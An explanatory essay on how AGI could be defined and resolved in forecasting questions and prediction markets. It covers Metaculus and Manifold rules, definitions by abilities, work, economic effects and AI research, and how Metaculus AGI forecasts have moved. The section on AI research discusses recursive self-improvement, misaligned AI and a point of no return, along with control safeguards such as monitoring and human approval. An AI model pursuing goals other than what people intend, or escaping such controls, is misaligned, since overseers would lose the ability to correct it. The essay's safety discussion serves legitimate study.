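# How AGI can be defined for forecasting and resolution, and the risks of testing AI research ability directly

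## Why the arrival of AGI is hard to forecast and to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about how broad that range has to be and how well the AI has to perform within it. Forecasting sites and prediction markets nevertheless ask the public when AGI will arrive, and thousands of people have answered. To resolve these questions, someone must eventually decide whether AGI has arrived.

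Events in September 2026 showed how hard it could be to rule on whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. A week later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

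People who have thought about AGI for years also disagree about what counts as AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reported the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI came with the first large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computing power than today's models need. The two could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A forecaster who had bet on AGI by the end of 2026 would win or lose depending on which of them judged the bet.

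### How a forecasting question works

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform that grew out of the work of two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Its users assign probabilities to future events, and the platform scores their forecasts. A question's headline usually takes the form "Will X happen by date Y?" or "When will X happen?" The resolution criteria below it set out the conditions for settling the question and how it will be settled. Users can enter or change forecasts until the closing date. The resolution date is when the question's writer expects the answer to be known, though this is often a guess.

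The resolver is the person, panel or platform that rules on the outcome. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, but for the few it considers most important, the platform appoints a Resolution Council of one or more people whose ruling stands. Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and administrators follow the written text wherever they can, even if the background notes on the same page suggest a different reading. This matters for AGI because a reader who sees only the headline may imagine something very different from what the criteria describe.

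A yes/no question normally resolves as yes or no, while a "when" question resolves as a date or as falling outside the question's range. For example, a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would first fly resolved as later than March 29, 2022, the end of its range.

Questions that fail have two further outcomes, and nobody receives a score in either case. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, for example because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, because the writer failed to foresee the case or assumed something that turned out false. AGI questions could fail in either way. A company might announce that an internal model had passed the required test but let no outsider examine it, which would leave the facts in doubt. Or the criteria might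 require a single system to pass after companies had moved on to large teams of cooperating systems, in which case the facts would be clear but the criteria wouldn't cover them.

Manifold is a prediction market, a site where people trade shares in the outcomes of events, and it uses play money that can't be converted to cash. Anyone can open a market, and whoever opens it also resolves it. Moderators overturn a ruling only in exceptional circumstances. The creator can also settle a yes/no market at a percentage in between. Manifold's founders defended this arrangement in *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, arguing that a strict demand for objective criteria drives people to ask narrow questions, like the drunk who searches under the streetlight because the light is better there. They have a point, since a question about AGI loses something when a writer makes it narrow.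 But traders then have to forecast the creator's judgment as well as the event.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, claims authority over real-money prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket in the United States. New contracts on registered exchanges rose from an average of five a year between 2006 and 2020 to about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), with sports reportedly making up more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume. Under the rule that the Commission proposed in June 2026, a lack of clear and objective resolution criteria would count against a contract. The Commission approved a final rule on December 4, The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reported. A real-money exchange would have a much harder time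 defending a criterion such as "I'll use my judgment", which a creator on Manifold can write under a question about AGI.

### What a price and a median date mean

Suppose a share costs 30 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects a profit of 0.40 × $1 − $0.30, or 10 cents, on each share, so the trader buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 20% would instead buy the opposite share, which costs 70 cents and pays $1 if AGI does not arrive by that date, and this pushes the price of the first share down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and people read 30 cents as a 30% chance.

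Market prices are only approximately equal to the probabilities of outcomes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes the favorite-longshot bias as a central regularity of betting markets. In this bias, the prices of likely and unlikely outcomes do not match how often those outcomes occur. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million trades in Kalshi's sports contracts and found that prices matched actual frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply as expiry approached.

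Markets on AGI have an additional trouble, which is that they can tie up money for years. Suppose the 30-cent share resolves in five years. A trader who believes the true chance is 33% expects to make 3 cents on 30, or 10%. One who believes it is 27% expects to make 3 cents on the 70 that the opposite share costs, a little over 4%. A bond yielding 4% a year would return about 22% over the same period, so neither has much reason to trade. The bet against AGI is the worse of the two, so doubters drop out sooner and the price drifts up toward 50 cents. (For a share that costs more than 50 cents, the drift runs downward.)

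*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites an earlier study of real markets that put the distortion at roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. Maresca's own experiment used language models as traders and compared markets lasting four days with markets lasting two years. The longer wait added a bias of only 0.72 points, and paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do, removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Simulated traders may well behave more sensibly than people, so the true bias could be higher. Even an error of 10 points would matter less than the question of what the price refers to. Strictly, a price of 30 cents means the market estimates a 30% chance that the resolver will rule yes under the written criteria, so whether it is also a forecast of AGI depends on those criteria.

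Forecasters on Metaculus state their probabilities directly instead of trading shares. For a "when" question, they spread those probabilities over possible dates. The platform combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. The community median date is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. This is not necessarily the most likely date, and forecasters may be very uncertain about it. In late October 2026, the median for the "first general AI system" was November 2030, with a displayed range from March 2028 to October 2036. The different definition used for a "weakly general" system moved the median about three years earlier, to September 2027.

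### Three demands on a definition

A forecasting question needs an operational definition of AGI, meaning one stated as observations or tests that a third party could carry out. A good definition should track what people care about, be clear enough that two honest judges would agree on whether a given AI meets it, and be possible to check in time to resolve the question.

A clearly worded question can still fail to track what people care about if it relies on a proxy that doesn't always match the event itself. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The launch took place, but the contract resolved as no because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. Gil doesn't think the writers were obviously careless, since the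 department usually does report such launches.

It is hard to get judges to agree on whether a prediction came true. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, nobody was sure what counted as regular, or as a restaurant. They brought in an arbiter who, Gil reports, was not certain of the verdict even after giving it. To catch such problems early, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test devised by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant, who sees the whole future, could say definitively whether the criteria were met. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because nobody has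 said how to tell one kind of AI goal from another, and "Has AGI arrived?" is underspecified in the same way.

A forecasting question can be ambiguous even if it sets a numerical threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society. If a question asked whether Astra passed 90% without naming the set-up, two honest judges could give opposite answers.

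In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to settle rigorously, by which point it may be too late to act. They suggest a mixed portfolio, in which some questions are easy to settle but of doubtful relevance and others are relevant but hard to settle. They also propose scoring skilled forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, which gives feedback within days. This can help identify who is thinking carefully about AGI, but it can't establish whether AGI has arrived. Administrators' time is another constraint, since Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, with exceptions for important ones.

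An invented example shows how the demands conflict. Maria wants to know whether AI will be able to do any office job by the end of 2030, and she writes the question in those words. At the deadline, two judges examine a system that keeps accounts and drafts contracts very well but botches every negotiation. One rules yes and the other no, both in good faith. Maria could have used an exam instead, with a pass mark of 90% on a thousand set tasks. The judges would then agree within an afternoon, but the system that passed might fail at any job lasting longer than a day. Or she could have required a hundred companies to hand all their desk work to the AI for three years while auditors compared the results. That test would come close to what she wants to know and leave the judges little to dispute, but the answer might arrive years after the office workers she hoped to warn had lost their jobs.

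### Why AI research is a special case

A late answer is a nuisance for Maria, but a late answer about AI research could be far worse. AI research is the work of designing, training and improving AI systems, including the engineering work of writing code, choosing and running experiments, and working out from the results what to try next. An AI that excels at this work could change the next AI, including how good that AI is at law, whereas an AI that excels at law changes law firms. If the next AI is also a better researcher, it can build a better successor in turn. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. How fast it would run is uncertain, because each improvement might make the next one easier or harder to find, and experiments still take time and computing power.

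The fear is that such a loop could carry AI past a point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. That point could come well before the catastrophe itself, while the catastrophe is still hard to see coming. It may also be a gradual loss of options rather than a single moment, which would make it harder to notice.

Two lines of work aim to prevent this. Superalignment means getting AI systems that are more capable than people to reliably pursue what people intend. It is difficult partly because people would have to judge work they can't fully follow. Control means using safeguards designed to prevent serious harm even if an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people intend. These safeguards include monitoring the AI's actions, limiting its access to computers and requiring human approval for risky steps.

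The ability that matters most for safety may therefore be the most dangerous to demonstrate. The most convincing test of whether an AI can do the work of a leading company's researcher is to give it that researcher's tools, computing power and freedom, and see whether it produces better AI. If it does, the trial has created a better AI and may have started the self-improvement loop that people wanted to be warned about. Without adequate superalignment or control, a positive result could come after the point of no return. A smaller, more restricted trial would be safer, but judges would then have to argue about whether success in it shows that the AI could do the whole job.

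## Choosing what AGI should mean

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in whether they refer to mental abilities, paid work, effects on the world, or AI research. Whoever writes a forecasting question has to pick one before drafting criteria, and the choice can move the forecast by decades.

### Mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which results rise and fall together. Almost all major IQ tests now draw on it.

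Hendrycks and colleagues took ten areas from the map and made each worth 10% of the total. An AI that masters all ten scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

| Area (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
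| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
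| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each area has parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people believe 2, planning 1, and adapting to a rule revealed only through feedback 1. GPT-5 got half the points for induction and none for adapting, so it scored 7 out of 10. Its zero for memory storage came from failing tasks such as recalling the plot of a movie the user had shown it the weekend before.

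This definition is close in breadth to what many people mean by AGI. Judges could still disagree about a score, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of exam questions. They chose this approach so that evaluators can use the best tests available and a company can't pass by training on the answers, and they accept that different graders may publish different scores. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both long overtaken, so anyone resolving a question about a current model would have to grade it or find someone who had. The bar is also higher than the one-sentence definition suggests, so someone who reads only that sentence will probably expect AGI too soon. A score of 100% requires mastery of every area, and plenty of well-educated adults can't keep a beat or do calculus.

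Equal weights are another weak point. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that putting two areas on the same scale doesn't make them comparable, since a 5-point gain in one may represent far more progress than a 5-point gain in the other. Adding up the scores also lets a strength in one area offset a failure in another, which is fine for a rough index but not when the failure would stop the AI from doing the job.

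Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to fix the adding-up problem with a family of stricter averages:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores reduce the result more. An AI that scores 90% in one area and 10% in another averages 50% across the two at p = 1, 30% as p approaches 0 and 18% at p = −1. Fourati averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowered GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (the figure Fourati worked from) to 24%.

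The stricter score also has arbitrary parts. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its result at p = 0 should be exactly zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. A different tiny number or a different range for p would give a different result.

A forecasting question avoids most of this trouble if its criteria require 100%, because each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten areas do. With any lower threshold, the problem remains. For example, an AI could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and a question could likewise set a minimum for each area.

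Even a perfect score might mislead. Reynolds points out that an AI could pass tests in law, mathematics and coding because it is generally capable, or because it is good at short, self-contained questions and bad at everything else. It is also unclear whether a framework of human abilities fits machines. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single common factor explained 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024 but only 64% once reasoning models arrived.

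### DeepMind's levels and "minimal AGI"

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ranking AI against people on a scale called the levels of AGI. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive (non-physical) tasks. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarizes the higher levels as beating 90%, 99% and finally all people. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI fitted many existing definitions best but that OpenAI's definition was closer to the 99% level, so two people can use "AGI" to mean systems two levels apart.

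The scale shows where such disagreements lie, but a resolver couldn't apply it as written. They would need a list of tasks to judge "most cognitive tasks", and Morris and colleagues acknowledged that classifying systems unambiguously would take a standard benchmark that didn't exist. Metaculus avoids this problem by naming particular tests in its criteria. The scale also has only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this and proposed five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

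DeepMind began to fill the gap in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into its own set of ten faculties. These include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The paper proposes giving an AI and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, having an independent party audit the results, and reporting what share of the people the AI beats in each faculty. It criticizes earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. The proposed method can't yet resolve a forecasting question either, because the paper reports large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

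A definition of AGI must also specify whom to compare the AI with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) refer to the median human and treat this as equivalent to Competent AGI. But the median adult can't program at all, so an AI could beat the median adult at programming years before it beat the median programmer. Genewein and colleagues say they don't need a precise threshold, because intelligence is a continuum and their subject is what comes after AGI. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a resolver who has to rule yes or no needs a precise threshold.

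Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked on all three of these papers, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his proposed test, in which the AI must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams with full access to its inner workings must search for months without finding a weak point.

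This is a good way to catch an AI that has only learned to pass the test. It would take months, though, and the company would have to give the team access to its system. Legg would also have to define what counts as a weak point, since any team that studied a person for months would find several.

In September 2026 Legg said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived and stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The forecast is slightly ambiguous, because "by 2028" may or may not include 2028 itself.

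Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has set a much higher bar. In January 2026, he said AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or invent a new genre of art. He also required physical skill at the level of elite athletes, which the other DeepMind definitions leave out. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes these remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). At that time Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. By October he expected it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If both men still mean what they said earlier, Legg is forecasting a system comparable to a capable all-round office worker, while Hassabis is forecasting one that matches the greatest scientists, artists and athletes.

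### Work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many people fear AGI or look forward to it because of what it would do to jobs, so this definition addresses their concerns more directly than a memory test does.

OpenAI's definition would be hard to use for settling a question, because "most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours worked or the wages paid. An AI that did everything programmers, lawyers and accountants do, but no physical work, would do a much larger share of the world's work by wages than by hours. The definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't intend to include it, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They also object that a definition based on economic value seems to require companies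 to deploy the AI, which laws or customs could delay for years after the AI was capable of the work. Profit is an even simpler economic measure, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once had a figure of $100 billion in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product can make billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

The "drop-in remote worker" is easier to picture. It comes from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagined an agent that a company takes on like a new employee. It would message colleagues, use the company's software and spend weeks completing a large project by itself. Ren and Khoja (2025) turned this into a forecasting question in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* and gave it a 65% chance by the end of 2027, counting systems that a company uses only internally. Someone could test such an agent in a month or two. But a remote worker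 can be a copy editor or a chip designer, so the criteria would need to specify which jobs the agent has to do and how much help it may get from colleagues.

In January 2026, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which a judge could actually run (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-center operator and then taking real calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional. Because the judge doesn't reveal the task in advance, a company can't tune its system to it.

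Ng doesn't specify how many jobs the AI has to try, which heavily affects the result. Suppose an AI can do 80% of all remote jobs, and the judge picks jobs at random. It would pass a single trial 80% of the time, three in a row about 51% of the time, and ten in a row about 11% of the time. The question's writer has to decide whether 80% should count as AGI, but we would learn very little from a single trial about what share of jobs the AI can do. Ng's proposal could become one of the better criteria if someone fixed the number of jobs, how to choose them and the required pass rate, and paid for the professionals.

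### Effects on the world

Some forecasters care more about AI's effects than its capabilities. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a change would matter to everybody, but a resolver would struggle to date it, just as nobody could say on which day the Industrial Revolution began.

One way to make the idea more definite is to ask what share of paid work AI could do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, did this in a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answer gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people were paid to do at the time of the survey, and a 50% chance that it would be able to automate 99% of them within 50 years. Because this definition depends on what AI is able to do, a resolver would still have to test the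 AI on an enormous range of tasks.

Economic growth is easier to observe. Ren and Khoja gave a 75% chance that inflation-adjusted world output will double within some four-year period ending by the end of 2040. That requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of around 3%, doubling takes more than 20 years, so judges would have little trouble recognizing the event. Statistical agencies would publish the figures anyway, so nobody would need access to an AI company's systems.

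The drawback is that growth comes late. Companies first have to adopt the AI, build data centers and factories, and reorganize their work around it, and statisticians then need time to measure the growth. A very capable AI could also do great harm without raising output at all. A question about growth is therefore nearly useless as a warning, though it can help someone plan a pension.

### AI research

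The remaining definitions identify AGI, or a level of danger, by whether AI can do the work of AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues call one version "Recursive AI", an AI that can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and produce markedly better AI without human input. They list it separately from AGI because it could arrive earlier or later. An AI might design excellent training runs while failing at music and mental rotation, or it might match a well-educated adult in everything and still be a mediocre researcher, because most well-educated adults would be. This kind of definition leaves out most human abilities, but it focuses directly on the one that could start recursive self-improvement. Its weaknesses are that a few companies hold the evidence and that the most realistic test may be dangerous.

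### How far wording moves a forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On a separate question, it gave a 50% chance by 2116 of full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

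The date for full automation is 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, when it should be no later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or a school principal does, including the parts of the job that nobody writes down.

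The earlier survey of 352 researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a large gap. It put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 45 years away and the one for full automation of labor 122 years away. AI has since advanced so much that neither survey's dates are much use as forecasts today, but they still show how much the wording matters. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT was changing many people's minds about AI, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made more than five times as much difference.

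Smaller phrases, such as "more cheaply", can also change when a question resolves. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose an AI can do a job that pays $100,000 a year, but costs $10 million a year to run. At that rate, it would take a little over three years to become cheaper than the employee, so a question that includes "more cheaply" would resolve that much later than one that doesn't, even though the AI's ability had not changed.

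### Whether to drop the word

Definitions of AGI differ so much that some people would rather not use the term. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) called the term "not very useful". It argued that there is no single point to watch for because AI gets good at different things at different times, and that an AI could threaten national security while being unable to fold clothes. It recommended tracking specific dangerous abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

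Seven months later, Hendrycks was the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*. The two positions are closer than they look, because the later paper also treats AIs that could cause a pandemic or wage cyberwarfare as separate milestones. Ren and Khoja forecast one part of the definition separately, giving an 80% chance that an AI would score at least 8 out of 10 on long-term memory storage by the end of 2028. Forecasters have also been moving toward separate milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave separate names to AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do every digital task.

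A defender of the term "AGI" can answer that a list of specific events leaves out breadth, which the term was always meant to capture. A forecaster could correctly answer every question about legal briefs, video games and number theory, yet miss the arrival of an AI that can learn any office job in a week, because nobody had put it on the list. The public will also keep saying "AGI" whatever forecasters do, so if careful people abandon the term, companies will define it. Ng complains that companies claim to be close to AGI by quietly lowering the bar, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding where to invest.

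Both points have some merit, but they support defining AGI in public debate more than they support leaving it undefined in a forecasting question. A resolver can rule only on an event, but an event can be both specific and broad. One example is "An AI passes Ng's test in at least 36 of 40 remote jobs drawn at random." Resolving a specific question can still require judgment. Ren and Khoja leave two of their mathematics questions to one mathematician, Daniel Litt, and their question about AI hallucinations depends partly on what people widely acknowledge. But whether an AI's proof is good enough for a leading journal is a much narrower dispute than whether the AI is generally intelligent.

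People who worry mainly about self-improvement have a stronger reason to name the event they are worried about in the forecasting question. If AI can do AI research before it can do everything else, a question about general ability will still be unresolved when the danger begins.

| Family | Strength | Weakness | How someone would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities | Covers a wide range and shows where an AI falls short | Depends on the choice of tests, weights and comparison group; a high score may not carry over to real work | Give the AI and a sample of people the same unpublished tasks, with a minimum score in every area |
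| Work | Close to what the public means by AGI | "Most work" is ambiguous, and a trial in one job proves little | Have judges compare the AI with skilled professionals over several days in many randomly chosen jobs |
| Effects on the world | Matters to everyone and needs no access to the AI | Arrives late, and causes other than AI can contribute | Read published statistics, such as the growth of world output |
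| AI research | Bears most directly on how fast AI could improve itself | Leaves out other abilities; the evidence is mostly inside companies, and a realistic trial could be dangerous | Combine limited research tasks with audited company records on who does the research and how fast it advances |

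## Setting criteria with benchmarks and Turing tests

The most cited crowd forecasts of AGI come from two Metaculus questions, number 3479 on a "weakly general" system and number 5121 on a general one. Each defines its system by four tests. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Both also include a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person.

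### What the two questions require

Question 3479 opened in January 2020. The headline at first referred to AGI outright, as in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the words "weakly general" came later. In that early wording, an AI has to do all of the following:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots.
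2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for instance, "it" has to be the trophy.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
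4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours' worth of play.

The question's writer thought a typical college-educated person could easily do all four. This is an overestimate, since three in four students score below the required SAT mark.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that one system has to do all the tasks. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs under a common label.

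The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote. The official date is the day the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the ruling comes much later.

Question 5121 followed in August 2020 with harder tests. A market that copies it, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves an earlier wording:

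1. Pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges ask difficult questions in order to unmask the machine.
2. Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
3. Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in many subjects compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject.
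4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, with only the first answer counting.

The conversation and the car each require only one demonstration. The "unified" clause applies here too. The author and two experts also have a larger role, because their vote can settle the question by itself instead of only resolving a dispute.

By March 2026 the question no longer set a minimum for each subject and required only the 90% average on the exam questions, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A high score in one subject can therefore make up for a low score in another, and forecasts from 2021 and 2026 appear on the same graph but refer to slightly different events.

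### How the forecasts have moved

The table shows the community median on several dates for two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The dates in parentheses span the middle half of the forecast, so forecasters put a 25% chance on a date before that range and 25% on a date after it. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute recorded the figures for 2022.

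| When people forecast | Weakly general system (3479) | General system (5121) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Late 2024 | October 2026 (September 2025 to May 2029) | | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
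| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |

The AGI forecast shifted most early on. The Decoder reported that it had moved about 25 years closer since early 2020, when only question 3479 existed. Since late 2024, the median for the weakly general system has moved almost eleven months further away, even though AI improved very quickly over those two years. The most likely explanation is that forecasters now doubt that anyone will demonstrate the ability, rather than that AI will have it.

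The October 2026 range supports this reading because it begins on September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Taken literally, the range means forecasters saw a 25% chance that the public already knew of a qualifying system but nobody had yet ruled on it. Some of that 25% may come from forecasts that people never updated.

The choice of forecasters also makes a large difference. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier contests, and 89 experts. One question was close to 5121 but replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Metaculus users gave 2040 for the version with the car. The three groups' dates therefore spanned 20 years on nearly the same criteria, and Metaculus users gave the earliest date even though their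 version looks harder.

### The Loebner Prize and what replaced it

The Loebner Prize was an odd criterion to use in Question 3479, which opened four months after the final contest. The inventor Hugh Loebner launched the prize in 1990, and specialists scorned it from the start. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) argued that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The organizers last held the contest in its traditional form in 2018. In 2019 they dropped the panel of judges and the human competitors, and the contest then lapsed without anyone having won the silver medal.

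In September 2021 someone nevertheless posted question 8025 on Metaculus, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous a month later, though annulling it might have been better, since the contest no longer existed.

Question 3479 avoids this problem because it requires only a test of the kind that would win silver. But the contest's rules varied. In 2008 and 2009, judges had five minutes to talk to a person and a program side by side, and from 2010 they had 25 minutes. The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reconstructs the last traditional format as four rounds in which each of four judges questioned one bot and one person for 25 minutes. To win silver, a bot had to fool half the judges.

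With only four judges, luck matters a lot. A machine that nobody can tell from a person has a 50% chance of fooling each judge, so its chance of fooling at least two of the four and winning the medal is 11/16, or 69%. A worse machine with a 30% chance of fooling each judge would still win 35% of the time. The word "reliably" in the criteria presumably requires repeated success, but the question doesn't specify how many contests the AI has to win.

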